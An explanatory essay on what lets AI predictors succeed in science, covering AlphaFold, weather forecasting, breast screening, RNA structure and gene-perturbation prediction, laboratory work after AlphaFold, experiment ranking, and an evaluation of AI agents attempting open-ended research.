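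When AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein outside the archive, the delay returns. One common method of measuring a structure requires crystals, and in the talk transcribed by InfoCaptor, Jumper recalls a typical paper in which they took more than a year to begin forming. He says laboratories add about 12,000 structures a year. At that rate, measuring all the roughly 200 million proteins in DeepMind's database of predictions would take more than 16,000 years.

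Biologists nevertheless got some quick feedback when DeepMind released the database in 2021, because many looked up proteins whose structures they had solved but not yet published. Jumper says in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *AlphaFold* (2025) that one scientist wondered how the company had obtained an unpublished structure. According to Jumper, his team already knew from its own tests roughly how AlphaFold 2 would do at CASP, but many biologists suspected that the contest had used easy proteins. They were persuaded when they checked the system on their own work.

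In breast screening, how long it takes to discover a mistake depends on what the system and the radiologists decide. If they recall a healthy woman, further tests will soon show that it was a false alarm, but a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. A manager who hires only people with high test scores never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed, and so may not find out for years whether the test works.

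Treatment can also distort the record, as with the chest drains in ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax images. Similarly, in another of Hogarth's hiring examples, the people a manager selects get excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test for their good performance.

Forecasters rarely face either problem. They learn what happened whether they predicted rain or sunshine, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. Hogarth was therefore right to call the meteorologist's environment kind, at least for ordinary weather. It becomes wicked for events outside the record, since Hogarth and colleagues list predicting beyond the range of past data among the mismatches.

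### Shared features and necessary features

All three fields had a fairly settled format for inputs and outputs, a large store of past cases, a common score for comparing rival groups' results, and a fast way to check predictions during development. The first three were weaker in imaging, where the relation between inputs and outputs was also unstable when a system moved to a new hospital. Only weather gave fast feedback once a system was in use.

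These features did not guarantee success. AlphaFold 2's rivals entered the same contest and had the same public archive, but they stayed far behind. Jumper says on Machine Learning Street Talk that his team's design and training ideas were worth a hundred times as much data. His estimate rests on the retraining experiment by Ahdritz and colleagues, which did not test both versions of AlphaFold on the same proteins, so the exact multiple is doubtful. Even so, most of the difference between the groups must have come from something other than data.

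A feature is necessary if no predictor could succeed without it, so a single success without the feature shows that it isn't necessary. AlphaFold 2 succeeded even though new protein structures take a long time to measure, so fast feedback in use isn't necessary. Medical imaging doesn't show that stability is unnecessary, because its strongest result, in the MASAI trial, came from a setting where conditions may have been stable enough.

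Three successes are very weak evidence that a feature is necessary, and no number of successes can prove it. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of journalists who study only successful businesses to learn what makes a business succeed. These journalists would not find out if failed businesses had done the same things.

Even if the three cases were a random sample of successful predictors, they could easily share a feature that a third or even half of all successful predictors lack. If a share q of all successful predictors lacked the feature, the chance that all three cases would have it is (1 − q)³. That chance is 34 per cent for q = 0.3, and it doesn't fall to 5 per cent until q reaches about 0.63.

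Two of the features are partly necessary by definition, because someone has to decide what a predictor receives and returns, and training needs some number to improve. Rival groups don't have to accept that number, but without an accepted score it is hard to convince others that the model works. Showing that recorded examples and stability are necessary would require checking whether prediction failed on problems that lack them.

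## What happens where a feature is missing, and can it be supplied?

RNA, like protein, is a chain molecule that often folds into a particular shape, but it is built from four main kinds of nucleotide instead of 20 amino acids. Predicting an RNA's shape from its sequence closely resembles the problem that AlphaFold 2 solved. The input and output are fixed, CASP runs blind tests for RNA too, and the chemistry is the same in every laboratory. But RNA lacks a large store of measured structures. Listgarten counts 1,663 as of 2022, about one for every hundred protein structures.

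### RNA structure

In 2024, 65 groups predicted the structures of 42 targets containing RNA or DNA for the sixteenth CASP contest. The assessors, Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, report the results mainly by TM-score:

TM = (1/L) Σ_i 1 / (1 + (d_i/d_0)²)

Here L is the number of nucleotides, d_i is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of nucleotide i after software aligns the two structures, and d_0 is a distance that depends on the molecule's length. A perfectly placed nucleotide adds 1 to the sum, and one that is off by d_0 adds a half. A score above 0.45 means the overall fold is right.

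At least one group found the right fold for 21 of the 36 single-molecule RNA targets, but only two of those 21 had no template in the archive. RNA modellers are therefore roughly where protein modellers were before AlphaFold. The top groups were all teams of human experts, and 12 groups did better than AlphaFold 3's public server.

RNA's flexibility explains little of the predictions' low scores, even though a flexible molecule may have no single correct structure. Kretsch and colleagues compared structures of the same RNA that separate laboratories had measured. When the measurements were reasonably sharp, the pairs scored between 0.8 and 1. Excluding targets with a very close template, predictions reached 0.8 for only three targets, all of which had a fairly good template and thousands of related sequences.

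Nucleotides pair up along the chain to form short helices, and the groups' predicted pairs were mostly right even without a template. The errors were in the rarer contacts that hold the helices together. These contacts often matter most to biologists. In *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, 12 of the laboratories that had measured the structures reported that predictions were often inaccurate in the regions most important to the molecule's function.

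The number of structures may not be the only obstacle. Ahdritz and colleagues' copy of AlphaFold 2 did fairly well with just 1,000 protein chains, but it had good alignments. RNA alignments are often much thinner. CASP16 included four RNAs from one family, all without a template, so their scores can help show what the alignment contributes. The RNA with the most related sequences (equivalent to 281 distinct ones) had a best score of 0.376, and the one with the fewest (16) had 0.284. More sequences seem to have helped, though both scores are below 0.45. The fold of one long RNA from another family, also with a large alignment, was predicted correctly without a template.

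A shortage of competitors isn't the obstacle either. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest that was open to anyone on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and drew more than 1,700 teams. They submitted programs instead of predictions, so no expert could adjust the results by hand. During the first phase, a public ranking showed each program's average score on hidden targets. The final test used 20 targets whose structures became public after entries had closed. Human experts had also attempted ten of these in RNA-Puzzles, a separate series of blind tests.

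| Entrant | Public ranking, 8 targets | Final test, 10 targets shared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| john | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| odat | 0.653 | 0.418 |
| Eigen | 0.615 | 0.425 |
| Vfold (human experts) | 0.461 | 0.507 |

The programs' large lead over the experts disappeared in the final test. In the first phase, teams could submit repeatedly and see their scores. For some targets, they also made their predictions almost a year after the experts, when more related structures were available. On the final ten targets, the differences between these four entrants were mostly too small to rule out chance.

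The winning program, john, mainly searched the archive for similar structures to use as templates. It used deep learning for some targets, but using templates alone would have raised its average score over all 20 final targets from 0.577 to 0.593. Lee and colleagues later combined ideas from several teams into one model, whose most important input was templates. It scored 0.640, but they built it after the answers were released.

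A newer method, RNAbpFlow, uses the sequence and a list of paired nucleotides, and needs no alignment. According to Technology Networks' *New AI Tool Rivals AlphaFold 3 in Mapping RNA*, it found the right overall structure for 12 of 14 RNAs, compared with eight for AlphaFold 3. The test was small, and human experts had already beaten AlphaFold 3. But the method fits the CASP16 results, because it starts from the pairing, which groups could already predict.

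Before the 2026 contest, CASP (2026) wrote that deep learning methods for RNA were usually no better than older ones, and that both "fail badly" without similar known structures. The organisers released 35 RNA targets that year. According to Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several protein categories, and first among automated servers for complexes of protein with RNA or DNA. These rankings only compare entrants with one another, so they don't show whether RNA prediction has become accurate.

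### How cells respond to genetic changes

Cells make RNA copies of their genes, and the number of copies of a gene measures its expression. Changing the expression of one gene often affects many others. A model that could predict these effects would let researchers test genetic changes on a computer before paying for the experiment. Several groups have trained large models on data from millions of single cells, partly for this purpose.

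Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these large models and two other neural networks with very simple methods. Their first test used an experiment in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs.

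One baseline added the effects of the two single changes: ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_0. Here y_0 is a gene's expression in unchanged cells, and y_A and y_B are its expression after each change alone, all on a logarithmic scale. If these values are 5, 6 and 7, the prediction for both changes is 8. This baseline does not use the pairs in the training data, yet all seven models had clearly larger errors. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same result with five random splits of the pairs and with several other scores.

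In a genetic interaction, two changes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Adding up the separate effects can't predict these interactions, which is a good reason to want a more complex model. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and an affected gene. None of the models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change, which amounts to guessing an interaction wherever the sum predicts a large effect.

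The second test covered genes that nobody had changed in the training data. The simplest baseline predicted the average result of the training experiments, whichever gene was changed. None of the neural networks consistently beat it. Three of the large models gave nearly the same prediction for most genes regardless of which gene had been changed, so they were close to predicting an average too.

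One fair criticism is that the study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. Poor use of the models is a less likely explanation for the result, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to review their code. Other teams reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), from the drug company Pfizer, describes a simple method that outperformed the best deep learning models. In *Systema*, averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment already tried on other cells.

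Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the seven models, compared it with an older neural network, a prediction of no change, and a method that spread effects through an estimated network of genes, but not with the plain average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues say that the linear model in another paper's comparison seems to have predicted no change for every new gene.

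The large models in cell biology learned from millions of cells, but most of that data shows what cells look like, not what happens when someone changes a gene. To learn that, a model needs examples of a genetic change together with its result. In the first test, the models had 162 such examples, although the experiment measured 19,264 genes, which could form about 186 million pairs.

The second test supports this explanation. A linear model first trained on genetic changes in a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods, while training on the large collections of unchanged cells gave only a small benefit. More data therefore helps mainly when it is about genetic changes.

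Researchers also disagree about how to score the models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, accepts that many comparisons favour simple baselines but says "the jury is still out", citing newer comparisons that use measures on which the large models do better. A score averaged over 1,000 genes can favour cautious predictions, much as squared error favours blurred weather forecasts, while someone looking for a drug target may care only about the few genes that respond strongly. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored only the genes that changed most, the baselines still did better, so changing which genes are scored is not enough to put the models they tested ahead. The field has yet to agree on a measure that matches what users need.

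### Protein design by general language models

Some recent results don't fit the list of features well. In *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reports that its general language models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. A user can ask for a protein that attaches to a given spot on a target, then change the prompt to ask how a small molecule would fit into a protein. Nobody has to fix the form of the input and output in advance or train a separate model for each task.

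OpenAI also had some designs made and tested in a laboratory. About 11 per cent attached to their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. At least one design showed signs of binding to each of the five targets. To judge the 11 per cent figure, we would need to know how often designs from a specialised tool attach to the same targets. Specialised models also supplied amino acid sequences for the designed shapes and helped choose which designs to test.

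Researchers outside the companies have found something similar. UA.News reports that Xinming Tu of the company Phylo tested language models on sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's Claude models did better than specialised models trained on large collections of protein sequences. Some scientists suspect that general models are partly repeating proteins from their training data. If so, that data already included the examples, mixed in with other material.

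The features therefore seem to apply most strictly to narrow models. A narrow model needs a fixed task and its own training set, whereas a general model can bring knowledge from elsewhere. But general training doesn't always make up for missing examples. It didn't for the large cell models, which had also learned from broad data before being given the specific task. One possible reason for the difference is that people have written a great deal about proteins, including their physics and chemistry, while the effects of most genetic changes are unknown.

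People still need a way to check a general model's answers, and here that took laboratory tests. OpenAI says its models are still clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure, which is the task with the best archive and contest. Specialised models keep their advantage where all the conditions for training them are in place. A model that writes and runs its own code to produce a design is also closer to an agent than AlphaFold is, so its success can't be credited to prediction alone.

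### Making or unlocking examples

The most direct way to supply missing examples is to pay laboratories for them. The copy of AlphaFold 2 did almost as well with 10,000 protein chains as with the full archive. If each new RNA structure cost $100,000, the figure Listgarten quotes for proteins, raising the total from 1,663 to 10,000 would cost about $830 million. That is far less than the cost of replacing the Protein Data Bank, and about a sixth of the $5 billion that investors gave Isomorphic Labs in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Even 10,000 structures might not be enough, because they would have to be varied and RNA would still have fewer related sequences to align.

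A cheaper option is to collect less detailed data. *Ribonanza* used chemical mapping, which measures how strongly each nucleotide reacts with certain chemicals. The reactions give clues about which nucleotides are paired but don't show where the atoms are. The researchers started a Kaggle contest with data on 800,000 RNA sequences for training and 300,000 for a public ranking. They reserved another million sequences for the final test and made most of them in the laboratory only after the contest had begun, so there were no answers to leak. These sequences were also longer than any in the training data, which tested whether the models could handle longer sequences.

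RibonanzaNet, a model from this work, later predicted an unusual pair of nucleotides in a CASP16 target. Only two of the contest's groups found that pair, and neither got the surrounding structure right. Large amounts of cheap data can improve the prediction of pairs without solving the problem of predicting three-dimensional structure.

Sometimes the examples exist but companies keep them private. The Protein Data Bank may hold only about 10,000 structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, according to an estimate reported by Inc. Russia, while drug companies have many more. Five of these companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, used 20,167 confidential structures to continue training OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3. The structures never left the companies, because each company trained the model on its own computers and shared only the changes to the model's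 internal numbers.

On 1,056 test structures, the resulting model made a highly accurate prediction more than half the time, compared with about a third for the original. It also did better than versions that individual companies had trained only on their own data. The work has not been peer reviewed, and outside researchers can't test the model freely. If the result holds, a shortage of public examples was limiting drug-binding prediction, and companies could ease that shortage without revealing their secrets.

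Combining data can be slow even when everyone is willing to share. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites an effort to make nine files from a public cancer-imaging archive compatible. The work took 329.5 hours over six months, and only 41 fields turned out to appear in three or more of the files. Channing and Ghosh blame this partly on a career system that rewards new models much more than good datasets. Collecting data in a hurry is also risky. For example, developers of COVID-19 imaging models compared X-rays of adult patients with X-rays of children.

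Listgarten argues that computer-generated examples can help only if they bring in new information from outside the model. Training a model directly on its own outputs adds none. She recounts that doctors with fewer than 2,000 MRI scans sometimes ask the computer vision researcher Alyosha Efros to generate more with AI, and that he distrusts doctors who ask. A physics simulation can add information because it contains laws that the model hasn't learned. So can a person who knows that a rotated protein is still the same protein and adds rotated copies to the training data. An outside check that throws away bad outputs also works.

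### Contests that need a laboratory

Contests are cheap to run when laboratories were going to measure the answers anyway, as with CASP. The drug-chemistry project OpenADMET works in a similar way. In one 2026 contest, entrants predicted how strongly 750 compounds would inhibit four enzymes that break down drugs in the body, while the organisers withheld the measurements. Inductive (2026), the company that won, says that more than 270 participants entered. It credits its win to having one of the industry's largest collections of such data, and calls data the bottleneck because each measurement takes weeks to months of expert work. The company sells models built on that collection, so it has a commercial interest in making these claims.

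Design contests cost more to run because nobody has yet measured the molecules that entrants invent. In AIntibody, a contest for designing antibodies, 29 organisations entered and the organisers had 511 antibodies made and tested under the same conditions. Aureka (2026), the winner of one of its three challenges, reports that its best design attached to the target about 2,000 times more tightly than the antibody it started from. Every design was for the same part of the coronavirus spike, one of the most thoroughly studied proteins, and the organisers supplied extensive laboratory data. The result shows what a model can do when examples are plentiful and someone pays to score its answers, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do with targets that few people have studied.

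A contest can also create an accepted score where none existed. The AIntibody organisers set rules for judging how easily a design could be turned into a drug, and also measured how tightly it attached. In cell biology, an equivalent contest would use a measure that drug researchers had agreed on beforehand. But a contest can't supply the examples entrants need. More than 1,700 teams worked on RNA, and their results still depended on whether the archive held similar examples.

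### Slow answers and changing conditions

Some predictions take years to check, however much money is available. Developing a drug takes about 12 years on average, according to Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. He thinks AI could cut that to about eight years within a decade, Hindustan Times reports. Even if he is right, a developer who predicts today that a new drug will work may wait most of a decade to find out.

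Money can pay for many trials at once, which gives a future model more examples to learn from, but it can't shorten a trial in which patients need two years to show an effect. Three such trials would take at least six years if each had to wait for the previous one's result, however many patients they enrolled.

Researchers often respond by measuring something that gives faster results, such as how tightly a drug attaches to its target. This helps them reject bad candidates early. But Hindustan Times points out that most drugs that fail in trials attach well to their targets, and the target turns out to be the wrong one for the disease. So even with a large archive and a respected contest, a model could become excellent at predicting attachment and still be poor at predicting whether patients will recover.

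Stability is a similar problem. A developer can buy scans from many hospitals so that a model learns to ignore the differences between them, and can pay for new training data when a scanner changes, but the next scanner may still differ. A change matters less when the old and new conditions are similar, and researchers can measure that similarity. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues transferred results from one cell line to another, their predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two. Researchers can't make this check for climate projections of the 2070s, because observations from that decade don't exist yet.

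## What work did people still do around the predictors?

Even a predictor that works well does only part of a research project, which can be divided into choosing a question, gathering data, predicting an answer, testing the prediction and acting on the result. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes a project on zebrafish reproduction in which scientists had identified a key protein, but nobody in their laboratory knew how to determine its structure. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure, and the scientists used the prediction to plan further experiments on what the protein does.

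The table shows who or what does each stage in the three fields, with breast screening in the MASAI trial standing for medical imaging.

| Stage | Protein structure | Weather | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Biologists pick a protein. | Weather services decide what to forecast. | Health authorities decide whom to screen. |
| Gathering data | Biologists sequence proteins, and software finds related sequences. | Instruments take readings, and a physics-based system combines them. | Clinic staff take the mammograms. |
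| Predicting | AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure. | The AI model computes the forecast. | Transpara gives a risk score, and radiologists read every mammogram. |
| Testing | Laboratories run experiments. | Later observations show what happened. | Further tests check the women recalled, and later cancers reveal some of the misses. |
| Acting | Biologists decide what to study next. | Forecasters issue warnings. | Doctors treat the patients. |

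AlphaFold 2 and the weather models took over the prediction stage, while Transpara took over only part of it. Transpara's score also determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but people had set that rule in advance.

Weather services repeat the same task every few hours, so once the starting data are ready, most of the remaining work is computing the forecast. But each biology project has its own question and needs its own experiments, so people have much more left to do, even with a perfect structure prediction.

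The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide the process differently, into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing them. They class AlphaFold as a strong aid to design. They expect human judgement to remain indispensable where data are sparse for roughly the next ten years, but they assume this in their model and did not measure it.

### Laboratory work after AlphaFold 2

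If predicted structures could replace measured ones, laboratories might have stopped measuring the structures of proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) tested whether they had, using records of 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. For each protein, they calculated coverage, the share of residues for which AlphaFold 2's confidence score is at least 70 out of 100. They then counted the structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank before and after DeepMind released its predictions in 2021.

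Their main equation for the number of deposits was

log E[Y_pt] = α_p + λ_t + β(Post_t × C_p) + controls.

Y_pt is the number of deposits for protein p in year t, and C_p is the protein's coverage. Post_t is 1 after 2021 and 0 before. The term α_p accounts for anything about a protein that stays the same, and λ_t for anything that affects all proteins in a given year. The controls account for other reasons trends might have changed after 2021, such as a protein's length or how often laboratories had already studied it. β then measures how much more deposits grew for well-predicted proteins than for badly predicted ones. If β is 0.493, for example, deposits for a fully covered protein grew e^0.493 = 1.64 times as much as for a protein with no coverage.

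Mohnen and Gans found that follow-up studies, meaning new structures of proteins that laboratories had already measured, rose by 64 per cent, and all deposits by 41 per cent. Few proteins have coverage near zero, so comparing the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins is more realistic. That comparison gives increases of 21 per cent for follow-up studies and 14 per cent for all deposits.

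The number of first structures of new proteins fell by an estimated 31 per cent after AlphaFold 2's release, but the researchers also found a fall when they repeated the analysis as if the release had happened in 2016. Part of the decline therefore began before AlphaFold 2, probably because laboratories had already measured the easiest proteins. After the release, laboratories' first structures of new proteins tended to be of proteins closely related to known ones.

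The follow-up work was mostly on things AlphaFold 2 doesn't predict. Deposits showing a protein in a new shape or attached to another molecule almost doubled. Those that only extended or refined the basic structure rose by 23 per cent, though that estimate is less certain.

Predictions also made some measurements easier. In X-ray crystallography, detectors record the strength of the scattered X-rays but not their phases (how the waves line up), so researchers usually need a similar structure as a starting model. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, report a sharp rise in the use of starting models after 2021, mainly for proteins with no similar measured structure.

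The 41 per cent figure depends heavily on the controls. In the raw data, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better electron microscopy, which helped laboratories measure large proteins and proteins in cell membranes. AlphaFold 2 tends to predict these proteins less well. If the controls don't fully remove the effect of better microscopy, or other effects like it, the estimate is wrong.

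The figure also compares some proteins with others, so it doesn't mean that laboratories as a whole produced 41 per cent more structures. Hill and Stein found that the overall rate had hardly changed. They also cite a study by Qian (2026) in which researchers moved away from well-predicted proteins. Mohnen and Gans think that different methods explain the conflict, but it is still uncertain how AlphaFold 2 changed which proteins researchers chose to measure. Laboratories continued to do a great deal of expensive measurement.

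Other biologists did turn to neglected proteins. Hill and Stein found that, after AlphaFold 2, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Like the zebrafish team, these researchers could often work from a prediction without anyone measuring the structure first.

Laboratories' choices about which proteins to measure also affect future predictors, which will learn from the structures deposited now. Mohnen and Gans estimate that deposits with a new fold fell by 62 per cent, though the earlier trend may account for some of this. A laboratory has little reason to correct the imbalance if it receives only part of a structure's value to future models. Somebody has to decide to fund measurements of unusual proteins, as the US Protein Structure Initiative did from 2000 to 2017. Even that programme,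 built for speed, obtained structures for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected.

### Structure in drug discovery

Chemists developing a drug usually make a compound, test it on the purified protein or on living cells, change it and test it again. A protein structure can suggest what to make next, but they can carry on without one. A Chemistry World column, written soon after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's predictions for most human proteins, argues that it is "very, very rare" for a missing structure to delay a drug project, though drug discovery was one of the main hopes for AlphaFold 2. Chemists also have to find out how the body absorbs and breaks down the compound and whether it is toxic, and the protein's structure reveals little about any of this.

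According to the column, the failure rate in clinical trials is 85 per cent, and the causes are choosing the wrong target in the body and unexpected side effects.

The claim about missing structures is a specialist's judgement, and the column gives no figures for it. Hill and Stein offer some indirect support. They looked for an increase in published tests of drug-like molecules on proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 had revealed, and found none in the first three years. But their data are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists may first need to learn more about what these proteins do. If so, missing structures were one of several obstacles.

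### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

How much a predictor speeds up a project depends on how long its step used to take. If the step takes a share p of the total time and the predictor makes it k times as fast, the whole project runs

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times as fast. If the step becomes instant, p/k is zero and S = 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a project takes ten years and predicting a structure replaces one year of laboratory work, or 10 per cent of the total. The project now takes nine years, so it runs 1.11 times as fast. If that step had taken 60 per cent of the time, the project would now take four years and run 2.5 times as fast. Both figures assume that the prediction takes no time, so a better predictor can't improve on them. Making the longer step only ten times as fast would still provide most of the gain, with the project running 2.17 times as fast.

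The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. In many drug projects, one team can determine the structure while another tests compounds. If the testing takes longer, getting the structure instantly saves no time, however long measuring it used to take. This is the reasoning behind the Chemistry World column's claim that finding the structure rarely determines how fast a project moves.

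In other cases the formula underestimates the gain. It holds the time for the other steps fixed, but a predicted structure can also help a laboratory interpret its X-ray data. It also leaves out projects that would not have gone ahead otherwise. According to Ryan Hill, a team like the one studying zebrafish would once have had to wait and hope that someone else solved the structure.

Predictions that prevent failures can be especially valuable. If 85 per cent of drugs entering trials fail, 15 out of every 100 succeed. If a predictor helped companies choose better targets and the failure rate fell to 70 per cent, 30 would succeed, even if the trials took just as long.

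### Ranking experiments without running them

A predictor can also help people decide which experiment to run. Suppose a drug works by blocking either protein A or protein B, and the two theories are equally likely. The uncertainty is then one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a test points to the correct theory with probability r, the information it should provide is

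I = 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

A test that is right 90 per cent of the time yields about 0.53 bits of information and leaves the favoured theory with a probability of 0.9. One that is right 60 per cent of the time yields about 0.03 bits and leaves the favoured theory at only 0.6. A test that is right half the time yields nothing, because it is no better than a coin toss. A laboratory would have to repeat the 60 per cent test more than 18 times, with independent errors, to learn as much as it would from one run of the 90 per cent test.

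The calculation needs only the probability of each result under each theory, which a model can estimate before anyone does the experiment. Bengio and colleagues want their proposed Scientist AI to rank experiments in this way. There are far too many possible experiments to evaluate one by one, so they would train a neural network to estimate how informative an experiment will be. The training examples would come from the Scientist AI itself:

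1. The system proposes an experiment.
2. It picks a theory at random, giving likelier theories a higher chance.
3. It assumes that this theory is true and generates a result for the experiment.
4. It calculates log₂[P(result | theory) / P(result)], which shows how strongly the result supports the theory.

For the 90 per cent test, step 4 gives log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 when the result is right and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 when it is wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, as before. A second network would learn to suggest experiments, favouring those with a high estimated value.

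The computer ranks the experiments using only the model's predictions, so the ranking is only as good as those predictions. If the model predicts that a test is right 90 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60 per cent, the computer will recommend a nearly useless experiment.

The true theory can also be missing from the model. Suppose the drug actually blocks a third protein, C, and none of the model's theories include that possibility. If its theories about A and B predict the same result for a test on protein C, the model will give that test a value of zero, even though the test could show that both theories are wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can't be sure of finding every good theory. They compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Their partial remedy is to include every theory scientists have already proposed,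 which would not help with a theory nobody has thought of.

The most informative experiment may be too expensive or dangerous to run. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Scientist AI screen out harmful experiments, and a laboratory could divide each experiment's expected information by its cost. People would still have to decide how much risk and expense to accept. If a laboratory always ran the top suggestion, the system would in effect choose the next step, even though people did the physical work.

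### Would general agents do more for health?

In February 2026, Guy Raveh commented on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI development in general. Raveh suggested speeding up beneficial tools while slowing down large language models. He wrote that most of AI's scientific advances so far seemed to have come from biological applications like AlphaFold.

In his reply that March, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) predicted that AlphaFold would do much less for human health than general-purpose agents able to replace workers in many jobs. He argued that medical progress depends on whole industries as well as research. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, for example, because they also needed an industry producing liquid helium on a large scale. He therefore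 doubted that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing. He added that agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

The MRI example is a good reason not to expect much from a predictor alone. But people eventually built both the helium industry and the scanners without AI agents, so advocates of prediction-only AI can answer that people will do the rest of the work again. This takes longer, which Aguirre accepts as a consequence of waiting for safer AI.

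Suppose, as an invented example, that a ten-year medical project consists of one year spent finding a structure, four years of other work that a capable agent could do on a computer, and five years of laboratory work and trials. A predictor that makes the first step instant shortens the project to nine years. An agent that also makes the other computer work instant shortens it to five. Relying on people for that work would therefore add four years, though this assumes an agent far more reliable than the record of research agents so far justifies.

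The five years of laboratory work and trials limit the agent as well. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, argued that a lack of ideas is not the main reason drugs take so long, and recalled that approval takes at least about seven years. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar calculation by the economist Chad Jones for the whole economy. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of economic output. Even if machines did all of it infinitely fast, output would rise by only 50 per cent, because the same speed-up formula gives 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

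Barnett could reply that general agents might help to design factories, organise trials and manage supplies, which would shorten some of the physical work too. His comparison with AlphaFold may well be right, because a system that can help with most of a project could save more time than one that handles a single step. But he doesn't estimate how much sooner cures would arrive.

He argues that delaying AI by a decade would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and old age among people whom faster medical progress might have saved. That figure is an upper limit because it counts almost everyone who would die of those causes during the decade. The number AI could save depends on how much of the delay in medicine comes from work that agents could do and how much comes from waiting to see whether patients get better.

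## Does open-ended research lack these features, and do agents manage without them?

In open-ended research, nobody has settled the question, the method and the test of success in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central question but not the paper, and the original authors graded what it produced. One of these investigations shows where the five features are missing.

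### One investigation, stage by stage

The question was how to design a detector of distribution shift for tabular foundation models, which are general-purpose models that make predictions from tables of data. People had already chosen this question, so the case was less open-ended than research can be. The table applies the five features to the remaining work.

| Stage | Settled input and output | Recorded examples | Stable relation | Accepted score | Short delay |
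|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an idea | No | Few | No | No | No |
| Designing a test of it | No | Some | Partly | No | No |
| Writing and running the code | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Interpreting the result | No | Few | Partly | No | No |
| Judging the finished paper | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Examples of researchers choosing ideas are scarce because papers mostly report the ideas that worked. Whether an idea is worth choosing also changes over time, since it stops being new once someone publishes it. Past experiments offer some guidance for designing a test, but there is no agreed measure of whether a dataset is varied enough to test the idea fairly. If the test fails, researchers can't tell from the result alone whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak.

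The last stage, peer review, looks more like medical imaging. The input is a paper, the output is a score, and there are plenty of past reviews, but reviewers disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

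The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in a program called OpenClaw that let it use a computer and delegate work to copies of itself. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate budget for computing, and web access. It did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running many experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed their colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agent to get stuck on errors at this stage.

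It did much worse at the stages without the features. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" and gave the paper 1 out of 6. The agent working on the other question, about the personas that language models adopt, got 2 out of 6.

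The failures don't match the table perfectly. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, even though choosing an idea has none of the five features. The agents struggled when those ideas failed and they needed better ones. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

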